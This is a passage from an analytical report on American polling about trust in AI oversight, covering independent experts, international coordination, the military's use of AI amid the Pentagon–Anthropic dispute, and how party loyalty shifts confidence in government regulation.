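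Vigers and Lall report that 54% wanted the US government to create rules for the companies and 53% wanted the companies to agree on a shared set, while only 16% wanted each company to write its own. People seem fairly comfortable with companies helping to write common standards, as long as someone else checks whether they meet them. This supports the idea that people distrust companies partly because they dislike any organization judging its own work.

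Independent experts also came first in trust ratings by Fathom (71%) and Anthropic (43%). Fathom promotes independent verification, so its result would be somewhat suspect on its own, but Gallup's finding supports it. The research organisation GovAI (2019) found that in 2018, before the current AI companies became well known, Americans most trusted universities and the military to build AI.

"Independent experts" have an unfair advantage in these polls because, unlike the federal government and the AI companies, they are not a specific organisation with a record that people can criticise. A real testing body would have a director, funders and past mistakes, and it would depend on the companies for access to their systems. If a pollster named such a body and said who paid for it, its rating would probably fall, because some people would not recognise the name and others would doubt its independence.

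Respondents may also disagree about who counts as independent. When Bryson Gillette asked whom people trusted for guidance on AI safety, the favoured sources included university researchers, international bodies, researchers at non-profits and independent technology journalists. None of these groups sells AI, which may be what many people mean by "independent".

### What people would give up

Most Americans say they would accept slower progress in exchange for outside checks. In Fathom's 2026 survey of 2,036 people, 86% thought trust and verification important "even if it slows innovation", almost as many as when the question didn't mention slowing innovation. A Quinnipiac University poll also found 86% in favour of making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if development slowed, according to El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*.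 In that poll, 69% thought it important for the United States to keep competing with China, so most people who wanted the standards must also have thought competing was important.

Mentioning a downside is a weak test, however, because people can agree with the statement without giving anything up. Fathom also made people choose between competing policies, which produced a very different result on child safety. Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026) reports that 90% thought it important to verify that AI products for children are safe before anyone uses them. But Fathom found the public split when the alternative was faster release with continued monitoring. Some people evidently want a check but don't insist that it come before release.

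Support for international control is more fragile. Fathom asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. When the question mentioned no drawbacks, 83% supported slowing AGI development until researchers understood the risks better. Axios reports that only 47% supported international cooperation, and that support fell to 34% when respondents were told the United States would have to cede control.

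When people had to choose, though, 49% preferred international coordination on AGI and 41% preferred that the United States keep full control. The 34% came from a different question, which asked whether people support giving up control, and they could say no without choosing an alternative. In the forced choice, rejecting coordination meant choosing full national control, which some people who dislike giving up control may dislike even more. The forced choice also didn't specify how much control the country would lose.

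Gallup found a larger majority for cooperation, with 42% wanting to develop AI with a broad coalition of allies and friendly countries, 19% with a small group of the closest allies, and 14% alone. The majority was probably larger because the question left out China, and working with friendly countries need not give any of them a veto over American decisions. Even Republicans were more likely to choose the broad coalition (30%) than working alone (19%), although in Fathom's survey they were the only group to favour national control over coordination on AGI. A Republican could hold both views by wanting help from allies without giving them authority over American decisions.

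The multinational partnership in the survey by Sargent and colleagues would probably have received less support if respondents had been told that the United States would give up control over at least some decisions about the most capable systems. In the same survey, 72% rated US leadership in AI at 6 or higher out of 10. However, in June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults and found that 22% considered it not too important or not at all important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI.

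An American laboratory could test American models without giving foreigners any power over them, so someone who opposes international control can still support independent experts. In the Bryson Gillette survey, international scientific organisations were more popular than independent ones, but respondents did not have to weigh scientific advice against national control. If they had, the independent organisations might well have been more popular, particularly among Republicans.

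## Do people trust the military with AI?

In 2018, Americans had about as much confidence in their military to build AI as in university researchers. But when the US Department of War demanded freer use of Anthropic's models in early 2026, more people sided with the company than with the department. Polls on the dispute show firm opposition to using AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that fire without human approval. There is less evidence that people distrust the armed forces themselves, and it comes mainly from young people.

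### The 2018 baseline

In June 2018, YouGov asked 2,000 adults for GovAI how much confidence they had in various institutions to develop AI in the public interest (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019, *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*). Each respondent rated a random five of 15 institutions. Half had at least a fair amount of confidence in university researchers, 49% in the US military and 44% in technology companies. Confidence in intelligence agencies was slightly lower than in the military and about the same as in technology companies. Confidence in the federal government was lower still.

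Because each person rated only a third of the list, about 670 people rated the military. That gives a margin of error of nearly four points, so the military's five-point lead over technology companies could be due to chance.

Zhang and Dafoe also asked how much confidence people had in institutions to manage the development and use of AI. On this question, 41% had at least a fair amount of confidence in technology companies and 26% in the federal government, a gap far too large to be due to chance. People also gave relatively high ratings to scientific associations and international research organisations such as CERN, although about one in five did not know enough about these bodies to rate them. The military's 49% rating was for building AI, and people who thought the military could build AI well may not have wanted it to supervise AI built by others.

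Respondents may also have been rating the military's general reputation. Zhang and Dafoe cite a 2016 Pew survey in which an overwhelming majority trusted the military and scientists to act in the public interest, while 73% had little or no confidence in elected officials to do so. The ranking for AI two years later looks similar.

People had confidence in the military but were not enthusiastic about military AI. Zhang and Dafoe found that people agreed only weakly that the United States should invest more in it to keep up with China, even at the risk of a worse arms race. On average, they also agreed weakly that the United States should cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some American advantages. Support for the investment was slightly lower among those who first read a short article warning that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war.

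### Confidence in the military since 2018

Gallup asks Americans every year how much confidence they have in a list of institutions. The question doesn't mention AI, but the answers show how confidence in the military has changed since Zhang and Dafoe's survey. Gallup's *June Wave 1* (2026) reports that 74% had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in the military in 2018. That share fell to 60% by 2023 and was 61% in June 2026. Confidence in the military is still far higher than in the presidency (27%), large technology companies (20%) or Congress (9%).

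Confidence in the military fell in every party group up to 2023, according to Younis in *Confidence in U.S. Military Lowest in Over Two Decades*. Overall confidence has barely changed since then, but the parties have diverged. The Washington Times (2023) reported that 62% of Democrats were confident in the military that year. By June 2026, 42% of Democrats and 88% of Republicans were confident, a gap that Gallup's *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low* puts at 46 points.

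Forty-two percent of Democrats are confident in the military, compared with 61% at the end of Donald Trump's first term. People tend to trust federal institutions less when the other party holds the presidency, but Trump was president both times, so something about his second term must have lowered Democrats' confidence further. The Gallup question can't show whether the cause was the military's conduct, its civilian leaders or general gloom about national institutions.

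Democrats do not seem to have turned against people who serve. Maese, in *Majorities Across Parties Trust Veterans as Elected Leaders*, reports that 70% of Democrats would trust someone with military experience to do well in elected office, 28 points more than the share who have confidence in the military. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because the first includes people with only "a fair amount" of trust, a weaker standard than Gallup's "quite a lot". Still, the gap is larger than one would expect if Democrats' low confidence in the military were mostly about soldiers.

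### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

In late February 2026, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic a deadline to grant the military broader access to its Claude models or risk losing a $200 million contract. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. The administration wanted contracts to cover "all lawful uses", according to the Atlantic Council's *The Anthropic standoff reveals a larger crisis of trust over AI* (2026).

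The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government did this under two laws, and the designation let it bar contractors from using Anthropic's products. Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts. In August, a federal court in California ruled that one was invalid and that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for speaking publicly about AI policy.

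On September 25, however, a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the other designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the law concerns what a company does, whatever its motives. The majority found that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would stop Claude from doing national security work, since the company builds restrictions into Claude. The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their Pentagon work, but does not ban Claude from the rest of the federal government.

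Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. The administration urged the court on November 18 to refuse, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably take the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

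Pollsters asked about the dispute in February and March, months before these rulings, when it was new and many people had barely heard of it.

### Who should decide how the military uses AI?

For *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026), Change Research surveyed 1,541 registered voters from March 8 to 12. It asked what should happen if an AI company does not want the US military to use its software "for certain purposes". Among respondents, 42% said the company should have the right to decide, "regardless of what the military wants". Another 23% wanted the company and the military to work out a compromise, and 17% said the military should be able to use any important American technology whether or not the company agreed.

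The results depend heavily on how one counts the voters who favored a compromise. If they are added to each side's supporters, 65% of voters would give the company a say and 40% would give the military one. The firmest finding is that few voters wanted the military to have its way unconditionally.

Change Research then described the actual dispute, telling respondents that Anthropic limits military uses of its technology to prevent misuse and that Hegseth believes AI companies have a duty to support national defense without conditions. Forty-seven percent supported Anthropic, 31% supported Hegseth and his department, and 21% were not sure.

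Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 adults for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) on February 25, before the designation. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports that 67% thought technology companies have a responsibility to set limits on how customers use their products, even if the government wants to use them differently. On a second question, which gave both sides, 53% favoured letting AI companies restrict the use of their technology, "including banning its use for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons", while 29% wanted to require companies to give the military full access for national security.

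The last column of the table combines all respondents who did not take a side. For Change Research's general question, that includes the 23% who wanted a compromise.

| Poll | Subject of the question | Company's side | Government's side | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change Research, March | A company objects to certain military uses | 42% | 17% | 41% |
| Change Research, March | Anthropic's dispute with Hegseth | 47% | 31% | 21% |
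| ITIF, February | Company limits or full military access | 53% | 29% | 18% |
| ITIF, February | Emergency laws to make AI companies comply | 45% | 35% | 20% |
| ITIF, February | Penalties for Anthropic (people aware of the dispute only) | 50% | 35% | 15% |

The company's side leads in every row, by 10 to 25 points. In the ITIF poll, 56% of respondents had heard not much or nothing at all about the dispute and 12% had heard a lot, so many of the answers are reactions to a short description. People who knew of the dispute did not side with Anthropic by a wider margin. They called the penalties government overreach by 50% to 35%, compared with 47% to 29% in another ITIF figure, presumably for all adults.

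### Compelled access

ITIF came close to asking about compelled access when it asked about using emergency laws. People opposed using them by only 45% to 35%. Republicans were in favour by 54% to 29%, while Democrats were opposed by 57% to 28%.

Data for Progress, a progressive polling organisation, surveyed 1,251 likely voters from March 6 to 8. According to Demand Progress' *Voters Strongly Oppose Trump Admin's Plans to Use AI for Spying, War* (2026), 53% thought the government should not be able to make AI companies provide unrestricted access for military operations, and 66% opposed this when the purpose was to analyse American citizens' personal data.

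The 13-point difference is useful because both figures come from the same poll. Demand Progress campaigns against government surveillance, and its use of the word "unrestricted" probably raised opposition, but the word applied to both purposes, so it can't easily explain the difference. People evidently objected more when the access was for watching Americans. Among Republicans, 52% opposed compelled access for citizens' data. People were more evenly divided on military operations, with only a bare majority against compelled access given the margin of error of about 2.8 points.

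This evidence suggests that Americans would be fairly evenly split over the government using an AI model for logistics or intelligence on foreign armies, but that a large majority would oppose using one to search Americans' records. It doesn't show how people would react if the state bought a company's shares instead, since polls on public ownership mostly cover who should benefit from AI, not military use.

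### The armed forces, their leaders or the technology?

People could side with Anthropic because they distrust the armed forces, distrust Hegseth and the president, or dislike what the AI might do. Each motive should produce different poll results.

Polls show dislike of the technology more clearly than distrust of the military. In the ITIF poll, 79% said that a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force, including 81% of both Democrats and Republicans. Gallup found Republicans twice as confident in the military as Democrats, so distrust of the military can hardly explain why both groups wanted a human to decide. That human would be a member of the armed forces, and a person who trusts officers completely has good reason to want one of them to decide whether to fire.

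*Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* (Rocco, 2026) reports similar results from a Morning Consult poll for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group. Of the 2,200 adults surveyed from March 6 to 8, 75% agreed that decisions about lethal force should involve meaningful human judgment. The high figure is unsurprising because the statement's alternative was to leave such decisions "entirely to AI systems", which few people would want.

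Americans want human judgment in medicine as well as in the military. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 1,397 adults how they would want their medical scans read if AI had proved more accurate than a human. Of these, 81% wanted both AI and a human to read them, and only 3% wanted AI alone.

Many people also supported researching AI weapons but not deploying them. ITIF found that 49% wanted the United States to research AI-controlled weapons without deploying them, 21% wanted to develop and deploy them, and 13% opposed even research. In the same poll, 71% agreed that the country should research such weapons to understand them and defend itself against enemies who might use them. These views are compatible with the 2018 results, since people could be fairly confident that the military could build AI for the public good and still not want AI weapons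 deployed.

Opinions on AI surveillance depend on who is being watched. ITIF reports that 54% considered AI-powered mass surveillance too dangerous, while 30% saw it as necessary for safety. Even Republicans leaned towards "too dangerous", by 45% to 40%. But Quinnipiac found 45% in favour and 44% against when it asked about the military using AI in surveillance "for security purposes". The question didn't mention Americans or mass surveillance, and many respondents probably imagined a foreign threat. In the same poll, 36% supported the military using AI to select targets and 51% opposed it. Surveillance was thus more acceptable than targeting when the question didn't mention Americans. Data for Progress found the reverse when it compared military operations with citizens' data.

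Distrust of the leaders shows up mainly as a gap between the parties. When Change Research named Hegseth, Democrats sided with Anthropic by 78% to 4% and Republicans sided with Hegseth by 62% to 14%, a 64-point gap in support for Anthropic. ITIF's question about letting companies restrict their technology did not name him, and the gap was only 15 points, with 58% of Democrats and 43% of Republicans taking the company's side. The polls also differ in date and sample, but those differences seem too small to explain why one gap is so much larger.

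Naming Hegseth and describing the dispute do not seem to have won Anthropic more support overall. Among voters who took a side, about 71% chose the company in Change Research's general question, and about 60% did when the question described the dispute. Some who had wanted a compromise must have moved to Hegseth's side, and most of them were probably Republicans. Dislike of the Pentagon's leaders may explain why Democrats were nearly unanimous, but it can't explain why the company also led when no leader was named.

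The evidence on trust in the armed forces themselves is mixed. Voters from military families supported Anthropic over Hegseth by 44% to 35%. They were slightly less favourable to the company than voters in general, but people close to the military would probably not side with it if that meant distrusting soldiers.

Differences by age fit the distrust explanation better. In Gallup's 2026 survey, only 45% of adults under 35 had high confidence in the military, compared with 72% of those aged 55 and over. Quinnipiac found that Generation Z, the youngest adults, opposed using AI to select targets by 69% to 24%, while the oldest generation supported it by 47% to 32%. General anxiety about AI doesn't explain this age gap, because 78% of Generation Z and 82% of baby boomers were very or somewhat concerned about AI. Young people seem to object to the military's use of AI in particular, and low confidence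 in the military is a plausible reason.

Confidence in technology companies explains very little of Anthropic's support, which was higher among groups with less confidence in the industry. In Gallup's survey, 13% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans had high confidence in large technology companies, as did 12% of women and 26% of men. Yet Democrats were far more likely than Republicans to side with Anthropic, and women were more likely than men to say a company should decide how the military uses its software (48% to 36%).

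People may prefer whichever side is more cautious, which would explain why they backed the company in March but the government in Verasight's June survey. Many people may also see a safety regulator and an army as different things. Pollsters could separate the two explanations by asking about a case where the military wants stricter limits than the company does.

### Did the wording favour Anthropic?

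A supporter of the Pentagon could argue that the pollsters described the dispute in terms that favored Anthropic. ITIF's question tied the company's right to set limits to the two least popular uses of AI, so people had to side with the company to express their dislike of surveillance. Change Research made Anthropic sound more reasonable than Hegseth by saying the company set limits to prevent misuse and describing his position with the phrase "without conditions". Several poll sponsors also had a stake in the issue. ARI's president had signed a letter calling on Congress to investigate the designation, and Demand Progress was campaigning against the renewal of a surveillance law.

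The more serious objection is that respondents did not hear the government's best argument. The Pentagon asked for all *lawful* uses, so one can argue that Congress and the courts had already set the limits and that a private company should not add its own. Some of Change Research's respondents came up with this argument themselves. A Republican compared Anthropic to a company that sells forks but forbids people to hold them in their right hand, and added, "You don't get to dictate foreign policy." Another voter thought Anthropic gave up any say when it took the government's money. If the pollsters had asked whether a company or elected representatives should decide what the military may lawfully do, Anthropic would probably have received less support.

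Part of this criticism has good answers. The dispute was about surveillance and autonomous weapons, and a question that left them out would have hidden what Anthropic was refusing. ITIF also gave national security as a strong reason for the government's side. Change Research's general question mentioned neither surveillance nor autonomous weapons, and the company still led by 42% to 17%. In the Data for Progress poll, most respondents opposed compelled access even for military operations.

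The wording therefore probably increased the company's lead but did not create it. Data for Progress found 13 points more opposition when it asked about citizens' data than when it asked about military operations, which gives some idea of the size of the effect. An effect that large could turn a close result into a clear one. It may partly explain why ITIF found a 24-point lead when its question mentioned surveillance and autonomous weapons, but only a 10-point lead when it asked about emergency laws.

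Some evidence of the public reaction doesn't depend on how poll questions were worded. On February 27, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon and claimed it contained the same protections Anthropic had sought. Many people doubted this. According to the Atlantic Council, removals of the ChatGPT app rose by 295% overnight. This shows that some users cared enough to act, but daily removals start from a small number, so even a fourfold increase could still be a tiny share of all users.

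The Atlantic Council argues that the government's demand that AI companies allow all lawful uses goes against public opinion. It cites a finding that 80% of adults want the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security, even if this slows development. But someone who wants the government to regulate AI companies could also think the government should not have to follow those companies' rules. The questions about surveillance and lethal force support the claim much better.

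People's concerns also extended beyond the dispute. Morning Consult's *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* (2026) asked how concerned people were about six uses of AI. Of those surveyed, 53% were very concerned about government mass surveillance of Americans, 53% about other countries using military AI against the United States, 54% about AI-controlled weapons, and 56% about misinformation. Because these figures are so similar, they are weak evidence that Americans fear their own government's use of AI more than anyone else's.

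### Using AI and running it

These polls asked what the military may do with an AI system that a private company has built, not whether the military or the intelligence agencies should run the most capable systems. A person could oppose military control of AI development but let the army use a commercial model, or could want the state to build its own models so that the military doesn't depend on a company's permission.

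ITIF came closest to measuring this when it asked people whom they trust most on AI decisions. An independent scientific or ethics review board got 22%, the military and AI companies got 14% each, and 25% were not sure. In 2018, 49% were confident in the military to develop AI, but Zhang and Dafoe used trust ratings, whereas ITIF's figures appear to come from a forced choice, so the lower figure doesn't show that trust has collapsed. "AI decisions" could also mean anything from approving a weapon to setting rules for schools.

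In Gallup's general survey, the military has three times the support of large technology companies, but it only tied with AI companies when the subject was AI. Perhaps people who admire the armed forces think AI is outside the military's expertise. Others may have preferred the review board, as people often do when a list includes independent experts.

Even less is known about the intelligence agencies, because the 2018 survey is the only one of these in which respondents rated them on AI. Most later questions list "the government" as a single option, so people who choose it may be thinking of a safety regulator, the Pentagon or the National Security Agency. Someone who wants a civilian agency to inspect AI models may strongly object to a spy agency operating them. Repeating Zhang and Dafoe's survey would help if respondents rated the military and the intelligence agencies on managing AI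 as well as on building it.

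## How does party loyalty shape whom people trust?

Americans trust the federal government more when their own party holds the presidency. After Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, confidence in the government to regulate AI rose among Republicans and fell among Democrats. But Republicans and Democrats both wanted rules for AI under Joe Biden and still want them under Trump, so only some kinds of support for government control seem to depend on who is president.

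### The swing when the presidency changes hands

Since 1958, pollsters have asked Americans how often they trust the government in Washington to do what is right. *Public Trust in Government* (Bell, 2025) collects the results by party. The table shows the share who answered "just about always" or "most of the time" before and after the last four times the White House changed parties. The two surveys in each row come from the same pollster, and each party's figures include independents who lean towards it.

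| Change of president | Surveys compared | Democrats | Republicans | All adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bush to Obama | October 2008, June 2009 | 12% → 35% | 19% → 10% | 17% → 20% |
| Obama to Trump | October 2015, April 2017 | 26% → 15% | 11% → 28% | 19% → 20% |
| Trump to Biden | August 2020, April 2021 | 12% → 36% | 28% → 9% | 20% → 24% |
| Biden to Trump | May 2024, September 2025 | 35% → 9% | 11% → 26% | 22% → 17% |

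With each new president, trust rose in the president's party and fell in the other, by 9 to 26 points. The national figure never moved by more than 5 points, so someone who saw only that figure would think a new president made little difference.

People seem to react to who the president is before the government has done much. By February 9, 2025, less than three weeks after Trump took office, Democrats' trust had dropped from 35% to 15%. Trust shifted even before Bill Clinton took office on January 20, 1993. Between late October 1992 and January 14, it rose from 17% to 26% among Democrats and fell from 31% to 21% among Republicans. What a president does probably matters too, since each party's trust kept moving in the same direction between February and September 2025.

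The gap between the parties is widest when a question brings the president to mind. Gallup's *U.S. Trust in Government Depends Upon Party Control* reports that 92% of Republicans and 4% of Democrats trusted the executive branch in September 2025. Republican trust had risen 83 points in a year. The parties differ much less over Congress and the courts, and hardly at all over their state governments, which 68% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans trust.

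This party-in-power effect has grown since the 1970s, mostly because the president's opponents have lost trust. An average of 49% of them trusted the executive branch in the 1970s, compared with 7% this decade. Trust among the president's supporters rose from 75% to 87% over the same period. Gallup concludes that people once trusted the institutions themselves but now trust them only when their own party is in control.

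Independents' trust doesn't swing this way. Gallup found no meaningful change in it between 2024 and 2025, and the Partnership for Public Service's *The State of Public Trust in Government 2025* (2025) puts it at 19% before the change of president and 20% after. In the same survey, Democrats' trust fell from 39% to 31%, while Republicans' rose from 10% to 42%, according to E&E News' *Only 1 in 3 Americans trust the government, survey finds*. Democrats' trust fell much less in this survey than in Pew's, so the size of the swing depends on the question asked as well as on who is president.

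### The same reversal on AI

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) compares Pew's surveys from August 2024, when Biden was president, and February 2026. The table shows the share of each party with little or no confidence.

| Little or no confidence in | Party | 2024 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | Republicans | 70% | 61% | −9 |
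| | Democrats | 54% | 74% | +20 |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | Republicans | 60% | 53% | −7 |
| | Democrats | 59% | 65% | +6 |

In 2024, Republicans were 16 points more likely than Democrats to lack confidence in the government, but by 2026 they were 13 points less likely. The share lacking confidence fell 9 points among Republicans and rose 20 points among Democrats. These shifts partly cancelled out, so the national share rose only from 62% to 67%. Republicans and those who lean towards them made up 46% of adults in the 2026 survey, and Democrats and their leaners made up 49%. The Republican shift took about 4 points off the national figure (0.46 × 9), and the Democratic shift added about 10 (0.49 × 20). Together, they would raise the national figure by nearly 6 points. The difference from the actual rise of 5 points is small enough to come from rounding and from the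 few people who lean towards neither party.

In the full results from Pew Research Center (2026), the share with "not too much" confidence in the government was 41% both times, while the share with no confidence at all rose from 21% to 26%. The national increase in low confidence was therefore entirely in the most negative answer.

Party loyalty affects how many people lack confidence in the government to regulate AI, but most Democrats in 2024 and most Republicans in 2026 lacked it even though their own party held the White House. The share with little or no confidence was 54% among Democrats and 61% among Republicans.

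The shifts in views of companies almost exactly cancelled out, so the national figure was 59% both times. They also help show how much of the change in views of government is due to the presidency. If people had just become more or less comfortable with AI, their views of both should have moved by similar amounts.

Republicans' distrust fell by similar amounts for the government (9 points) and companies (7 points), so much of their new confidence in the government could come from a better opinion of AI in general. Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, report that the share of Republicans who were more concerned than excited about AI fell by 9 points between 2023 and June 2025, to 50%. Among Democrats it rose from 46% to 51%.

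Democrats' distrust of the government rose by 20 points, but their distrust of companies rose by only 6, so about 14 points of the rise seem specific to the government. This is a rough estimate, because opinions of the companies may also depend on the president. People who see AI executives as allies of Trump could trust those executives either more or less as a result.

Pew found a similar party gap in March 2025, two months after the change of president. According to Anderson and Bishop, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States "a lot" or "some" to regulate the use of AI effectively. Overall, 44% did, while only 25% had at least some confidence in the government in February 2026. Some of that difference may be a real decline, but the questions also differed. The 2025 survey asked about trust in "the U.S.", not confidence in the US government, and people can take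 "the U.S." to include courts, states and scientists. It also asked the same people about the European Union and China, and comparison with China can make the United States look better. The 2025 result is good evidence that the party gap appeared soon after the change of president, but it can't show whether confidence fell between 2025 and 2026.

### Do Democrats now distrust both?

Many Democrats now distrust both the government and the companies. In Pew's 2026 survey, 74% of Democrats lacked confidence in the government and 65% in companies, so at least 39% must have lacked confidence in both. The same calculation gives a minimum of 13% for Democrats in 2024 and 14% for Republicans in 2026. The true overlaps are probably much larger in both parties, since people who distrust one institution often distrust others.

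The companies' reputations have also become more partisan. The Axios Harris Poll 100 scores the reputations of the most visible brands in America. OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026, according to Axios. The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X. These are points on a scale, not percentages of people, and they reflect views of a company's products and leadership as well as its safety. Axios doesn't say whether OpenAI gained among Republicans or lost among Democrats. Based on Pew's figures, both seem to have happened to AI companies in general.

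Anthropic, the company in open conflict with the Trump administration, had a partisan gap of only 1 point. It ranked 15th overall, while OpenAI ranked 68th. The dispute may have narrowed the gap by making Anthropic more popular with Democrats and less popular with Republicans, cancelling out an advantage that other AI companies have among Republicans. But this was the poll's first year including Anthropic (The Washington Times, 2026), so there is no earlier score to compare. Many people outside the technology industry may also have had no strong opinion of the company.

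Democrats still trust governments other than the federal one. In Pew's March 2025 survey, 54% of them trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, 18 points more than the share who trusted the United States to do so. Only a third of Republicans trusted the EU. In September 2025, Gallup found that 79% of Democrats trusted their local government to handle local problems, up from 74% a year earlier. These results suggest that Democrats distrust the current federal government more than government in general. If so, their confidence in federal AI regulation should recover under a president they like.

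### Little loyalty to either party on AI

Party loyalty is weaker when people judge the parties on AI. In the September 2026 AP-NORC poll that Labow describes, 39% trusted neither party, 23% trusted the Democrats more, and 21% trusted the Republicans more. Nearly two in ten trusted both equally, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. Only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans chose their own party, and about three in ten in each group said neither party could do a good job.

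In the same poll, 31% of adults approved of Trump's handling of AI and 67% disapproved, including some Republicans and Republican leaners. If Republicans and leaners make up about 46% of adults, as in Pew's survey, at most about two-thirds of them approved.

People look more loyal when they have to choose a party. Fox News' *Meta’s $600B AI investment could reshape jobs and America's workforce* reports an April 2026 Fox News poll in which 51% of voters said the Democrats would handle AI better and 46% said the Republicans would. Almost everyone chose a party, and 84% of Republicans chose their own. The polls differ in date and sample, but the "neither" answer probably explains most of the gap between their results. Many Republicans seem to prefer their party to the Democrats on AI without thinking it would do well.

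An NBC News poll in March also found that voters did not trust either party to deal with AI adequately, according to The Washington Times (2026). Neither party seems to have an advantage on AI yet, so voters may still be open to persuasion if one takes a clear position.

### Agreement that AI needs rules

The parties agree much more on whether the government should act. Politico's *Poll* (2026) found in May that only 13% of 2024 Trump voters wanted the federal government to stay out of regulating AI and let the market decide. About three in four wanted it either to impose strict regulations or to set broad principles for companies. A voter who chose broad principles might accept something close to voluntary standards, which is far from strict regulation. Still, strikingly few chose the market, given that Trump himself was pushing to deregulate the industry.

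Republicans held this view before Trump returned to office. In July 2023, under Biden, Axios reported that majorities of voters from both parties supported federal regulation to control the risks of AI. The 2023 and 2026 questions are too different to show whether support grew or shrank, but Republicans broadly supported federal rules in both years, under presidents of different parties.

The AP-NORC poll found similar agreement on what the government should achieve. Democrats and Republicans were about equally likely to call keeping AI under human control, protecting workers and promoting innovation very important. They differed over goals that already divide them on other issues, with more Democrats wanting to limit environmental harm and more Republicans wanting to compete with China. Sanders's proposed transfer of stock had 64% support even with his name attached, which would be very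 hard to reach without many Republicans.

Democrats and Republicans may agree less than they used to about whether AI is advancing too quickly. YouGov (2026) found at the end of May that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought it was, a gap of 5 points. In the AP-NORC poll four months later, the gap was 22 points (76% and 54%). By then the leaders of several AI companies had called for a slowdown and Trump had opposed one, so some Republicans may have followed the president. But the two pollsters use different panels and wordings, and either difference could account for much of the change. YouGov could show whether the gap has grown by asking its own question again.

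### Would support for government control follow the president?

Republicans' confidence in the government rose under Trump, while Democrats' fell. Support for government control of AI might also shift with the president's party, but that depends on what people are asked to support.

Party loyalty is most likely to shape trust when people judge how well the government would do or whether a particular administration should use its power. Pew's figures show this for judgments of how well the government would do. Republicans' support for using emergency laws against AI companies during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows it for judgments about an administration's use of power. Republicans have traditionally been more suspicious than Democrats of government interference in business, so that support is hard to explain without their trust in the people who would use those laws.

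Party loyalty predicts people's confidence in the government better than it predicts who they think should hold authority. In Verasight's June 2026 survey, Democrats and Republicans were almost equally likely to give the government the final say in safety disputes, although Democrats had much less confidence in it. A Democrat may believe that officials under Trump would regulate badly but still prefer them to the companies, which most Democrats also distrust. A rule that gives companies the final say could also outlast any one presidency.

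Republicans' trust in the executive branch also does not mean they want the president to run AI policy. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, 11% of voters chose the president as overseer. Assuming a little under half of voters are Republicans, about three-quarters of Republican voters preferred someone else, even if everyone in that 11% was a Republican.

There could still be a party-in-power effect despite the equal numbers in Verasight's survey. Democrats generally favour regulation more, so suppose that 60% of them and 40% of Republicans would give the government the final say under a president nobody had feelings about. If having Trump in office lowered the Democratic figure by 10 points and raised the Republican figure by 10, both would be 50%. The parties would appear to agree, but under a Democratic president the figures could become 70% and 30%. Nobody knows whether there is such an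 effect, because Verasight has no result from before Trump took office.

A pollster could test this by asking the same questions before and after the next change of president, which is due in January 2029. The first survey should come before the November 2028 election, because trust can start to move between the election and the inauguration. If a Democrat wins and the inference is correct, within a few months Democrats should become more willing to give the government the final say, and Republicans less willing. Pew's shifts of 9 and 20 points give a rough idea of how large the changes might be. If confidence in the government reverses but answers about the final say don't change, the effect is limited to how people judge performance. If both parties move in the same direction, the cause is more likely to be an event or a change in the technology.

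The pollster should also repeat the questions about companies, to separate a reaction to the new president from a general change in opinions of AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked its core AI questions twice in 2026, but Trump was president both times, so its surveys can't test the effect of a new president.

If another Republican won the presidency, the party-in-power effect predicts that Democrats would remain distrustful, so a sharp recovery in their confidence would suggest that they had been reacting to Trump personally. One reason to suspect this is Gallup's observation that his second term was the first time that Democrats' confidence in American institutions fell and Republicans' surged when a Republican president took office.

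Pollsters could partly test whether support for government authority over AI depends on who is president before the next presidential term begins in 2029. In a split-sample experiment, they could ask one group whether "the Trump administration" should be able to block the release of a dangerous AI model, and ask other groups the same question about "the federal government" or "a federal safety agency". If the president matters, the gap between the parties should be widest for the first wording and narrowest for the agency. Pollsters could ask a fourth group about the same power under a Democratic president, much as the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled the economy better than Trump. Answers about an imaginary president may exaggerate loyalty, though, because respondents can support their side without having to live with the result.

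## Do events change whom people trust?

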